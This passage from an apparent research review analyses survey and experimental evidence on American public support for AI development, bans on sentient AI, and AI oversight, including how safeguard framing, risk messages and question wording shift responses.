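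Different answer options may explain part of the gap between the 69% support for a ban in Anthis and colleagues' survey and the 31% in Dreksler and colleagues' later one. Dreksler and colleagues offered "neither agree nor disagree", which 21% chose, and another 7% answered "I don't know". Anthis and colleagues measured moral concern on a six-point scale with no neutral answer, although people could choose "no opinion". If they used that scale for bans too, many people without firm views would have had to lean one way. Excluding both undecided groups from the later survey raises support for a ban from 31% to 43%, which would close about a third of the gap. Even if everyone who chose the neutral answer had supported the ban, the figure would be 56% of those with an opinion, still well below 69%.

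Some people may oppose government bans more than they support AI systems with feelings. In the 2024 survey, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience, ten points more than wanted governments to ban them. Excluding undecided respondents, the figure is 57%. If AIMS respondents were mainly thinking about whether sentient AI should exist, rather than how much power governments should have, this difference could explain much of the remaining gap.

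The proposed bans also differed. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, reports that 70% supported a "global ban" on developing sentience in AI. A global ban would, at least in principle, bind rival countries as well as the United States, so someone worried about losing a technological race could accept it while rejecting an American ban. The statement used by Dreksler and colleagues referred only to "governments", so it is unclear whether other countries would take part.

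The definitions could raise or lower support for a ban. AIMS emphasized suffering, which may have prompted concern for the AI as a victim but may also have made the technology seem less likely. Early in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 47% of the public thought AI would never be capable of positive or negative experiences, while 24% thought it would never have subjective experience. A person who thinks sentient AI is impossible might support a ban because nothing would be lost, or oppose it as pointless.

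The samples differed too. Dreksler and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay, and balanced their sample by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. About 57% of their public respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. Anthis and colleagues recruited from several online panels and weighted their results to match census figures, including those for education. In those figures, about 34% of adults have a degree. If Prolific users are unusually comfortable with AI, that would lower support for a ban, because frequent AI users were more opposed to one. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the 38-point gap.

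The dates are a weaker explanation. The 2023 AIMS questions came within months of ChatGPT's release and a widely publicized open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so alarm may have been unusually high. But in Pew's repeated polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since the summer of 2023. The dates could explain the gap only if people had become much less worried about sentient AI while staying about as worried about AI in general.

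The answer options and the wording are therefore the most likely main causes, but only an experiment could confirm this. Researchers could randomly assign people from the same sample to one question or the other, then vary the scale, the word "global" and the definition separately.

Whatever the true level of support for a ban on AI sentience, AIMS gives some evidence about why people support it. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of respondents supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids, almost the same share as for a ban on AI sentience. Humans can already suffer, so a ban on enhancing them would not prevent the creation of a new kind of being that can suffer. The Sentience Institute suggests instead that people may feel that human distinctiveness is threatened, prefer the status quo, or see all advanced AI as risky.

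Sixty-three percent also supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. This proposal doesn't mention feelings, yet it got nearly as much support as a ban on sentient AI, so most supporters of the sentient AI ban are probably not thinking about AI that might suffer. However, similar percentages can have different causes, and some people may want to ban sentient AI to protect the AI and smarter-than-human AI to protect everyone else.

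### Experiments that change moral concern

All these results describe what people think. To find out whether perceived moral status changes support, researchers must vary how people perceive the AI.

A review by Harris and Anthis, cited by Anthis and colleagues, found that people have much less moral concern for AI than for humans, but that they have more concern for an AI when it seems to have autonomy, a mind or a human-like appearance, or when it responds verbally to harm. In AIMS, respondents likewise expressed more concern for human-like companion robots (3.34 on a scale from 1 to 5) than for machine-like cleaning robots (2.66) or AI video game characters (2.46).

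Anthis and colleagues also summarize an experiment in which Lima and others tried to change people's minds about AI rights. They presented eleven possible rights to 1,270 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and to 164 people from another panel. Participants tended to reject most of the rights, including freedom of speech and the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment.

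Each participant then received one of four messages that corrected common misconceptions about AI rights. The messages significantly increased support for those rights. The most effective one gave examples of nonhumans that already have rights and duties, which made rights for AI seem a realistic possibility. It apparently increased support by changing what people thought the law could do, without persuading anyone that AI can feel.

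In another experiment that Anthis and colleagues describe, Spence and others showed 167 undergraduates a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition supporting rights for robots. Forty-six percent said they would sign. Support did not differ between the two groups, although a robot asking for its own rights might have seemed more like a possible victim. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

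None of these three studies measured support for AI development. More moral concern could lower it, because people don't want developers to create something that may suffer. It could also raise it, if people see AI systems as beings that deserve to exist. Frequent AI users are both more concerned about AI welfare and more supportive of building such systems, so the second possibility is realistic.

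### An experiment to separate the routes

The safeguards experiment can't separate the two routes either, because all three versions described a system that may have subjective experience. A better test would vary both whether the system can feel and whether it has safeguards, with a separate group reading about each of the four combinations.

Researchers would need to run this test twice with different participants. The safeguards would protect the AI in one run and people in the other. The two routes predict different results:

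| Type of safeguard | If people mainly worry about the AI as a victim | If people mainly fear the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-welfare | Safeguards raise support more when the AI can feel | Safeguards have little effect for either AI |
| Human-safety | Safeguards have about the same effect for both AIs | Safeguards raise support more when the AI can feel |

The threat route's prediction for AI-welfare safeguards does not hold for people who think a suffering AI might turn against its developers, because they would also value those safeguards more when the AI can feel. A survey could help identify this group by first asking respondents how much they support development and then asking how likely they think the system is to harm people.

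The quantity to estimate is the difference between two safeguard effects:

(feeling AI with safeguards − feeling AI without) − (unfeeling AI with safeguards − unfeeling AI without)

In the original experiment, the public's mean support was 0.95 higher with safeguards than without them. Suppose that this effect were half as large for an AI that cannot feel, or 0.475. The difference between the two effects would then also be 0.475. With a standard deviation of 1.3 on the five-point scale, the number of people needed in each group is

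4 × 1.3² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.475² ≈ 235

The 4 appears because the estimate combines four group means, each with its own random error. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each run would need about 940 people, or 1,880 in total. Adding two groups per run that read nothing about safeguards would show whether good and bad news still have unequal effects, and would bring the total to 2,820. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people.

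The descriptions would need careful wording, because people may infer more from "can feel" than the researchers intend. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 68% of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to be as good a therapist as a skilled human, and 61% thought it would need subjective experience to act as a fair judge. Readers might therefore support the system that can feel because they assume it is more capable. Stating that both systems do the same tasks equally well would reduce this problem.

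Some participants may not believe that an AI system can feel, which could also weaken the results. The public's median estimate was a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Researchers could ask participants at the end how likely they think it is that the system can feel. If the answers barely differed between groups, a null result would mean only that the descriptions had failed to change participants' beliefs.

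Safeguards against suffering may also seem odd in a system that cannot feel. The text could explain that the company introduced them as a precaution before scientists ruled out feelings. If the safeguards still raised support, people would probably be rewarding the company for its caution, since the system could not suffer.

Finally, researchers could test whether believing an AI has moral status matters separately from believing it can feel. A few weeks before the study, they could ask participants whether society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for those systems' own sake. If welfare safeguards raise support because people care about the AI for its own sake, safeguards for an AI that can feel should raise support mostly among participants who agreed. If support rose just as much among those who disagreed, that concern could not be the main reason.

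## How descriptions of AI's risks and benefits change support

Most of what people read about AI, including news stories and speeches, describes what AI may do, such as speeding up medical diagnosis or eliminating jobs, without mentioning safeguards. Experiments with messages like these measure how much opinion changes when people learn only about risks or benefits. The results give a rough idea of how much of the response to hearing that AI has no safeguards could be a response to any bad news about AI.

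The messages described here are all about AI's effects on people and the environment, so responses to them don't measure concern for AI systems themselves. Nearly all are emphasis frames.

### Single sentences and whole articles

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested one-sentence messages about AI on 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. In March 2020, they gave all participants a definition of AI. One randomly chosen group also read that some people think AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some people think AI is dangerous and could even end humanity. A third group read both sentences, and the control group read only the definition.

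Everyone then said how much they supported AI development, public funding for AI research and a ban on AI. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into an index from 0 to 4. The mean was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 after the frightening one. Neither group that read a sentence differed significantly from the control group, but the 0.18 difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant.

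In the safeguards experiment, which used a scale of the same length, the public's responses to the two messages differed by 0.95 points. One likely reason for this larger effect is that the safeguards experiment gave people a new fact about a specific project, whereas a sentence about what "some say" contains little they haven't heard before. The index also averages three opinions that can change separately, so it could hide a larger effect on one of them.

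Pictures alone made no clear difference to support, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence beside images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening sentence beside images of murderous AIs from films. The gap is about half a point, but comparing the two most extreme of 16 combinations tends to exaggerate the true difference.

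Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits, a similar article about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The two articles covered the same topics, such as education, where one predicted personalized teaching and the other warned that students might never learn to write properly. Compared with the definition alone, the benefits article raised support for further AI development by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67 points.

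These figures call for caution for two reasons. The published results give the same pair of numbers for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the people left in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested than the control group. The exclusion affects both article groups in the same way, so the gap of 0.91 between them is more reliable than either group's comparison with the control group.

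### Messages about energy and jobs

Testing messages about a single effect of AI can show whether they change opinion on that subject alone or on AI as a whole. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific and gave each a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or neither. Those given the positive text read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Those given the negative text read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland.

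Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group's mean was 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

The effects on support for policy were smaller and less certain. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was already 41.7 in the control group, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the negative text raised it by 5.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that the positive text lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). They also used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. On the more common two-sided test, even the rise after the negative text would narrowly miss the 5% level (p ≈ 0.054).

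The negative text also lowered people's rating of AI's likely effect on humanity by 10.5 points and made them expect to use chatbots less in the following six months. The positive text had no significant effect on either answer. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because the positive text was about energy use in buildings, while the negative one was about AI technologies more broadly, with ChatGPT as its example. They did not ask people directly whether companies should continue developing AI.

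In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested economic messages in a larger experiment. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three randomly chosen groups each read a short statement about AI and automation by a different fictional politician, while a control group of 3,304 read none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and the third called the effects uncertain and mentioned both possibilities.

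In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

These effects can't be attributed to the predictions alone, because each politician also promised policies. The pessimist promised to protect workers from AI and automation, which is in effect a safeguard for people. Readers may have wanted intervention because they feared the danger or because they liked the promised protection. "Intervene" is also vague, since a government can intervene by subsidizing AI or by restricting it. The question therefore measures demand for government action rather than opposition to AI development.

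The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the change was not statistically significant. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries. However, a rough calculation from their published standard errors gives a gap of 8 points between Italy and Germany, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14. Choosing the two most extreme countries to compare makes a chance difference more likely, but I still hesitate to assume that a message tested in one country will work equally well in another.

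### Whether bad news has the larger effect

The public's support fell 3.5 times as much after the "no safeguards" message as it rose after the "safeguards" message. If this is simply because people give more weight to bad news, ordinary messages about AI's risks should also have larger effects than messages about its benefits. The table divides the risk message's effect by the benefit message's effect, ignoring direction.

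| Experiment | What people were asked about | Risk effect ÷ benefit effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Support for AI | 1.0 |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Support for further AI development | 2.8 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment | 1.4 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental regulation of AI companies | 1.3 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Subsidies for AI heating and cooling systems | 0.4 |
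| Battiston and colleagues | Whether politicians should intervene | 2.6 |

Ratios based on small effects are unstable, and the one for Bingaman and colleagues is especially uncertain because neither sentence they tested had a clear effect. The risk message usually had the larger effect, but support for subsidizing AI heating and cooling systems rose by 15.4 points after the positive text and fell by only 6.3 after the negative one. This is possibly because the positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is the purpose of the subsidies. People probably respond most to a message that bears directly on the question, whether it is positive or negative.

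A negative text can also shift people's views more than a positive one because of where people start. Brodeur and colleagues checked that participants had understood the environmental texts by asking what each one implied about AI's effect on the environment. The average answer was above 70 for the positive texts and below −70 for the negative ones. The control group's mean was 8.5, which is about 61.5 points from 70 and 78.5 points from −70. The positive text moved people about 20.5 points, or 33% of the way to 70, and the negative text moved them about 29.4 points, or 37% of the way to −70.

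The two percentages are close, so most of the imbalance may come from the negative text being further from what people already believed. The calculation is approximate because the average answers were somewhat beyond 70 and −70, but it uses the same reasoning as the assumed-safeguards explanation.

The news articles provide the best evidence here that negative information changes support for AI development more than positive information does. The negative article lowered support by 0.43 points more than the positive article raised it, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. However, excluding people who read too quickly could have produced some or all of this difference. If the remaining readers were already about 0.2 points less supportive of AI than the control group, the true effects of the two articles would be nearly equal in size.

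These experiments provide no evidence that bad news about AI always has several times the effect of good news. If the ratio of 3.5 in the safeguards experiment is accurate, something besides a general tendency to react more strongly to bad news probably contributed to it.

### Which risks move people

Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether to warn people of human extinction or of closer dangers, such as losing a job. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend warning of closer dangers, based partly on a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. On average, messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages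 about children also scored highly, and their scores varied less than those for any other theme.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise rate equally.

However, the test shows which messages people find compelling, and these may differ from the ones that change their minds. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't compare people's opinions before and after they read the messages, so they didn't measure persuasion. Someone already worried about work may pick a message about jobs because they agree with it, even if it doesn't change their opinion.

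The scores also only compare the messages with each other. If a message appears 100 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 20 times and the least compelling 35 times, its simplest score is (20 − 35) / 100 = −0.15. Since every question produces one winner and one loser, the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Neither a high score nor a negative one therefore shows whether a message persuades people.

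Three messages are also too few to represent everything that could be said about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. The low score for existential risk could also reflect the messages chosen, although that theme ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail, such as people's reluctance to think about death. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. They also work for advocacy and policy organizations that want to mobilize the public, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

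*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, such as biased systems, or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, which fits the ranking in the message test. Headlines about existential risk increased their concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI.

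A theme can therefore rank low and still change opinion. Most people may find a warning about jobs more compelling because they already consider the danger real, while a warning about extinction may have more room to raise concern. Neither study shows which warning would lower support for AI development more.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, which predates current AI systems, as evidence that the public gives AI's societal risks relatively low priority.

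### An hour of argument about extinction

A headline or a single message gives people little reason to believe that AI could cause human extinction, but a longer argument might give them more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who heard such an argument at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns about advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. The event was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote.

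About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. These respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

People who knew little about the arguments beforehand changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard or read a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Two people are far too few to show that experts generally become less worried after such an event.

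The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher risk, even in an anonymous poll. A better design would randomly split those who wanted to attend into two groups, with one answering the second survey before the talk and the other answering it afterward.

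The audience was also self-selected. Its median estimate before the event was in the 40–60% range, whereas the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% on a similar question. People who choose to spend an evening on AI and extinction may be unusually open to the argument. But many had already heard it, and a less informed audience might have changed its estimates more.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes another survey, in which AI experts also changed their views little after reading texts about AI safety. They became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. People who have heard an argument before have less to learn from it, which would explain the small changes in both groups. It might also explain why a single sentence about dangers barely changed the American public's views in 2020, if people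 already knew the idea from films.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask their audience about a pause or a ban, so their surveys don't show whether higher estimates of the risk reduced support for AI development.

### When people hear both sides

People often hear about AI's risks and benefits in the same news story. Earlier research by Chong and Druckman, which Bingaman and colleagues draw on, suggests that opposing frames can cancel each other out even when each would change opinion alone. Bingaman and colleagues also mention a study that suggests otherwise.

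Two simple models predict what happens when people hear both sides. If the effects add up, then

effect of both = benefit effect + risk effect

If people average the messages instead, the combined effect is half that sum. When two messages have equal and opposite effects, both models predict no change.

In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, each sentence alone moved support by 0.09, in opposite directions, so either model predicts that people who read both would match the control group. People who read both averaged 2.55, compared with 2.50 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But neither sentence had a clear effect alone, so this is weak evidence that the two canceled out.

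The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is more informative because the effects were unequal. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A balanced statement should therefore raise demand by 4.1 points if the two effects add, or by about 2.1 if they average. It raised demand by 4.0 points, almost exactly the sum. However, sampling error could explain why the result differs from the average, and the balanced politician also promised a different set of policies from the other two.

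If the effects add up, people who hear equal amounts of good and bad news may still be less supportive than people who hear neither. In the news article experiment, reading both articles would change support by 0.24 − 0.67 = −0.43. If the effects average instead, the change would be about −0.22. Nobody in that experiment read both articles, so neither prediction was tested.

The effect of these descriptions also depends on what people already believe. Before showing the statements, Battiston and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words how AI and automation would affect jobs. Hearing the opposite view then moved people toward the middle. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had written pessimistic answers, and the pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among those who had written optimistic ones.

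The statements affected willingness to take political action as well as opinion. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI and automation, which matched the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements. The optimistic statement lowered the share willing to sign any petition by 3 points and the balanced one lowered it by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. A message can therefore increase demand for government action without making people more willing to campaign for it.

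About 43% of all participants said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3% went on to sign one on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The polling company required the link to appear at the end of the survey, which may have discouraged some people from signing. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat survey answers as predictions of what people will do.

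### How long the effects last

Bingaman et al. and Brodeur et al. measured opinion in the same survey in which people read the messages, so any effects they found could have disappeared within hours. To find out whether the effects in their own study lasted, Battiston et al. surveyed 2,991 of their participants again a couple of months later. They found no significant differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy.

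The effects had probably faded, but the follow-up was too small to show that they had disappeared. If people in each group returned at the same rate, about 865 of those who returned were from the control group and 694 had read the pessimistic statement. The standard error of the difference between these two groups would then be about 2.5 percentage points. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed one half that size.

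Battiston and colleagues note that major political events took place between the two surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. Those events reached every group, so they could remove a difference between the groups only indirectly, for instance by giving people other things to think about.

To explain the result, Battiston and colleagues cite research by Stantcheva indicating that priming, which brings a consideration to mind, has shorter-lived effects than new information. Most people have heard that AI may take jobs, and a politician's speech may only remind them of it. Learning that a particular company has no safeguards gives them new information, so the effect could last longer. It could also fade if people forget the fact or which company it was about.

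A follow-up to a safeguards experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking people, after they state their support, whether they remember if the project had safeguards. If support recovered only among those who had forgotten, the original effect would have depended on the information. If it recovered equally among those who remembered, people had probably grown used to the bad news or stopped caring about it. This comparison isn't randomized, so researchers could also remind a random half of the participants what they were told and see whether support falls again.

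## How question wording and the alternatives offered change support

The experiments described so far gave people different texts and then asked everyone the same question. Pollsters can also write safeguards into the answer options, for example by letting people choose between a ban and development under strict rules. The share who choose the ban then depends partly on the other option. All the safeguards in these polls are meant to protect people from AI rather than to protect AI systems.

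### One ban with two alternatives

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for banning new data centers in the respondent's community depended on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for government oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, 21% chose the data centers, and the rest were not sure. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to "guardrails", the institute's word for safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centers.

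The ban had the same wording in both questions. The 19-point drop is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about data centers. A person who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban in the first question and guardrails in the second.

The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) presents the drop in opposition as if the guardrails had changed people's minds. It also claims "majority support" for data centers with guardrails, but the 47% who chose them are a majority only if the 15% who were not sure are excluded.

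AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks answers down by age, party and other characteristics, lists all 1,007 respondents under each data-center question. Everyone therefore answered both questions, so differences between groups can't explain the drop. The institute's methodology note mentions split-sample experiments, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of a question, but these questions didn't use that design.

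Earlier questions may have influenced later answers. In the published order, people had already answered 22 questions about AI, several of which mentioned bioweapons or loss of control. They had also chosen between data centers with and without guardrails just before choosing between guardrails and a ban. Someone who had just picked guardrails may have picked them again to be consistent. Randomly assigning each person to only one of these questions would have avoided this problem.

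We also can't tell from the drop which guardrails mattered. The question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists several possible guardrails, including safety, security and transparency rules for AI systems and help for workers, such as retraining. Some people may have chosen the package because of the retraining. None of the listed guardrails deals with water use, noise or electricity bills, which are among the usual complaints about data centers.

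Other attractive conditions may raise support as much as safeguards do. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the clean-energy campaign group Climate Power, reports that voters were receptive to local data centers powered by wind and solar. The drop in the institute's survey may therefore partly reflect a general preference for development with conditions over development without them.

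### Whether people assume there are rules

Polls that don't mention safeguards hint at what people assume about them. Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens opposed a data center near their home. If most people assumed safeguards would be in place, opposition should have been closer to 38% than to 57%. The comparison is rough because saying you oppose something is different from choosing to ban it.

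More direct evidence comes from the 2025 survey conducted by Bryson Gillette and published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Half of the adults surveyed thought that AI able to match skilled human experts would be developed with minimal safeguards. News of safeguards for human safety might therefore raise support more than news of safeguards for AI welfare did in the experiment by Dreksler and colleagues.

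### How many people really want a ban

Based on the data-center questions, an estimated 19% to 25% of voters rank guardrails first, a ban second and no rules last. These voters choose a ban over no rules, but guardrails over a ban. A few people might do the reverse, choosing no rules over a ban but a ban over guardrails. The 19-point drop in support for the ban equals the first group minus the second, so the first group is at least 19% of voters. People in the second group would also have to prefer no rules to guardrails, and only 6% did when the institute offered those two options (73% chose guardrails), so the first group is at most 25%.

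The same method works for the institute's questions about AI itself. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to nearly the same ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

| Ranking | Local data centers | More powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
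| Ban first | 32–38% | 13–21% |
| Safeguards first, ban second, no rules last | 19–25% | 42–50% |

These estimates assume everyone has a fixed ranking. Between 13% and 22% answered "not sure" to each question, so the true ranges are wider.

At least half of those who chose the data-center ban over no rules seem to prefer it to guardrails too, compared with at most a third for the ban on more powerful AI. Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the alternative was no rules and 21% when it was guardrails, so reporting either figure without the alternative would be misleading. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% more as opposition to having no regulation than as support for prohibition.

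A longer list of options can make a ban look even less popular. In the same month, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) presented 1,000 adults with a range of policies. Only 17.7% wanted to ban the use of AI, and 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. That ban was much harsher than the institute's because it covered existing AI, so the longer list only partly explains the lower support.

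### Preferring an option without liking it

A forced choice shows which option people prefer, but not how strongly they support it. Suppose two voters rate their support for policies from 0 to 10. Both rate no regulation at 1, but one rates a ban at 2 and the other rates it at 9. Both would choose the ban, although the first voter dislikes it almost as much as no regulation.

People can also support one policy while preferring another. Voters in the June survey preferred required government review of advanced AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. After President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the AI Policy Institute found that three in four likely voters supported it. Trump's signature probably increased support, since 88% of Republicans supported the pledge, compared with 60% of Democrats.

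### The institute's poll of January 2025

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives results for three similar choices from a survey of 1,228 people conducted seventeen months earlier. The last column of the table leaves out respondents who were not sure.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 | First option's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 73–7 | 78–8 | 91% → 91% |
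| Standards or a ban | 58–20 | 66–21 | 74% → 76% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 48–18 | 63–17 | 73% → 79% |

Support for a ban over no regulation seems to have risen by 15 points, but the "not sure" share fell by the same amount, from 34% to 19%. Among people who chose one of the two, support for a ban rose by only 6 points. Fewer people may have been unsure because Americans had formed opinions about AI between the surveys. But the 2026 survey was also limited to likely voters, who probably follow politics more closely and are less often unsure.

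The wording also changed, from a ban on systems "larger" than existing ones in 2025 to a ban on "more powerful" ones in 2026. In 2025, the standards also required a government board to approve each advanced model before release. Most people still chose the standards, so strict safeguards didn't deter them.

News reports can make such results sound more extreme than they are. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* described the 48% as preferring to halt AI development entirely. The option they chose would have allowed larger systems once research had shown them to be safe, and would not have restricted smaller ones.

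### Eight questions about oversight

The institute's main response to doubts about wording is that respondents favored oversight however it worded the question. In the June survey, support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Support or oppose a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
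| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose government safety testing | 59% | 23% |

Respondents favored oversight by at least five to two every time. But the range of results doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the questions were about different policies. For example, someone may want the government to test models but trust companies to write the standards.

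The two questions about formal review give the best comparison. Formal review got 68% when the alternative was light-touch oversight and 65% when people were asked only whether they supported or opposed it, so the format made little difference. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported the 68% as the share who would support formal review, although it was the share who chose it over light-touch oversight. The mistake was harmless in this case, but it would be serious for the question about banning more powerful AI.

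### Adding an opposing view

YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some kinds of AI development, but one version of its question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. Respondents may take such a number as a hint about the right answer. This can create a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. Soon afterward, in April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults and tried to reduce the pressure to agree.

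In its survey question, Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed and added a short opposing view from others. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

The opposing view may not explain the lower support. One of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition, and its results were similar to the others, with 60% support and 21% opposition. Among people who took a side, support for a pause was 74% in that version and 67% in the Rethink Priorities survey. The remaining gap of 7 points could come from the more neutral wording or from differences between the samples.

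### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement they read. This agreement bias is a particular concern for the highest figures in the institute's June survey. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them.

A simple model gives an idea of how much the bias could matter. If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything, and a share *t* of the others agree sincerely, then

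observed agreement = a + (1 − a) × t

Suppose that one person in five agrees with everything. Support for the off switch among everyone else, *t*, is then (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 83%. Even a bias this strong would leave a large majority in favor.

Another statement, with which 84% agreed, had a different problem. It combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. People who accepted only one of them had no way to say so.

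Differences between older polls on regulation show how hard the bias is to isolate. Rethink Priorities lists a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022 that found 82% support and a Monmouth University poll from January 2023 that found 55%. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked whether people agreed with the statement that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", which contains a reason to agree. Monmouth asked whether people favored a federal agency like the one that approves drugs. But Rethink Priorities found 70% support with a question very similar to Monmouth's, so something besides format and wording must have mattered, perhaps the sample or the date.

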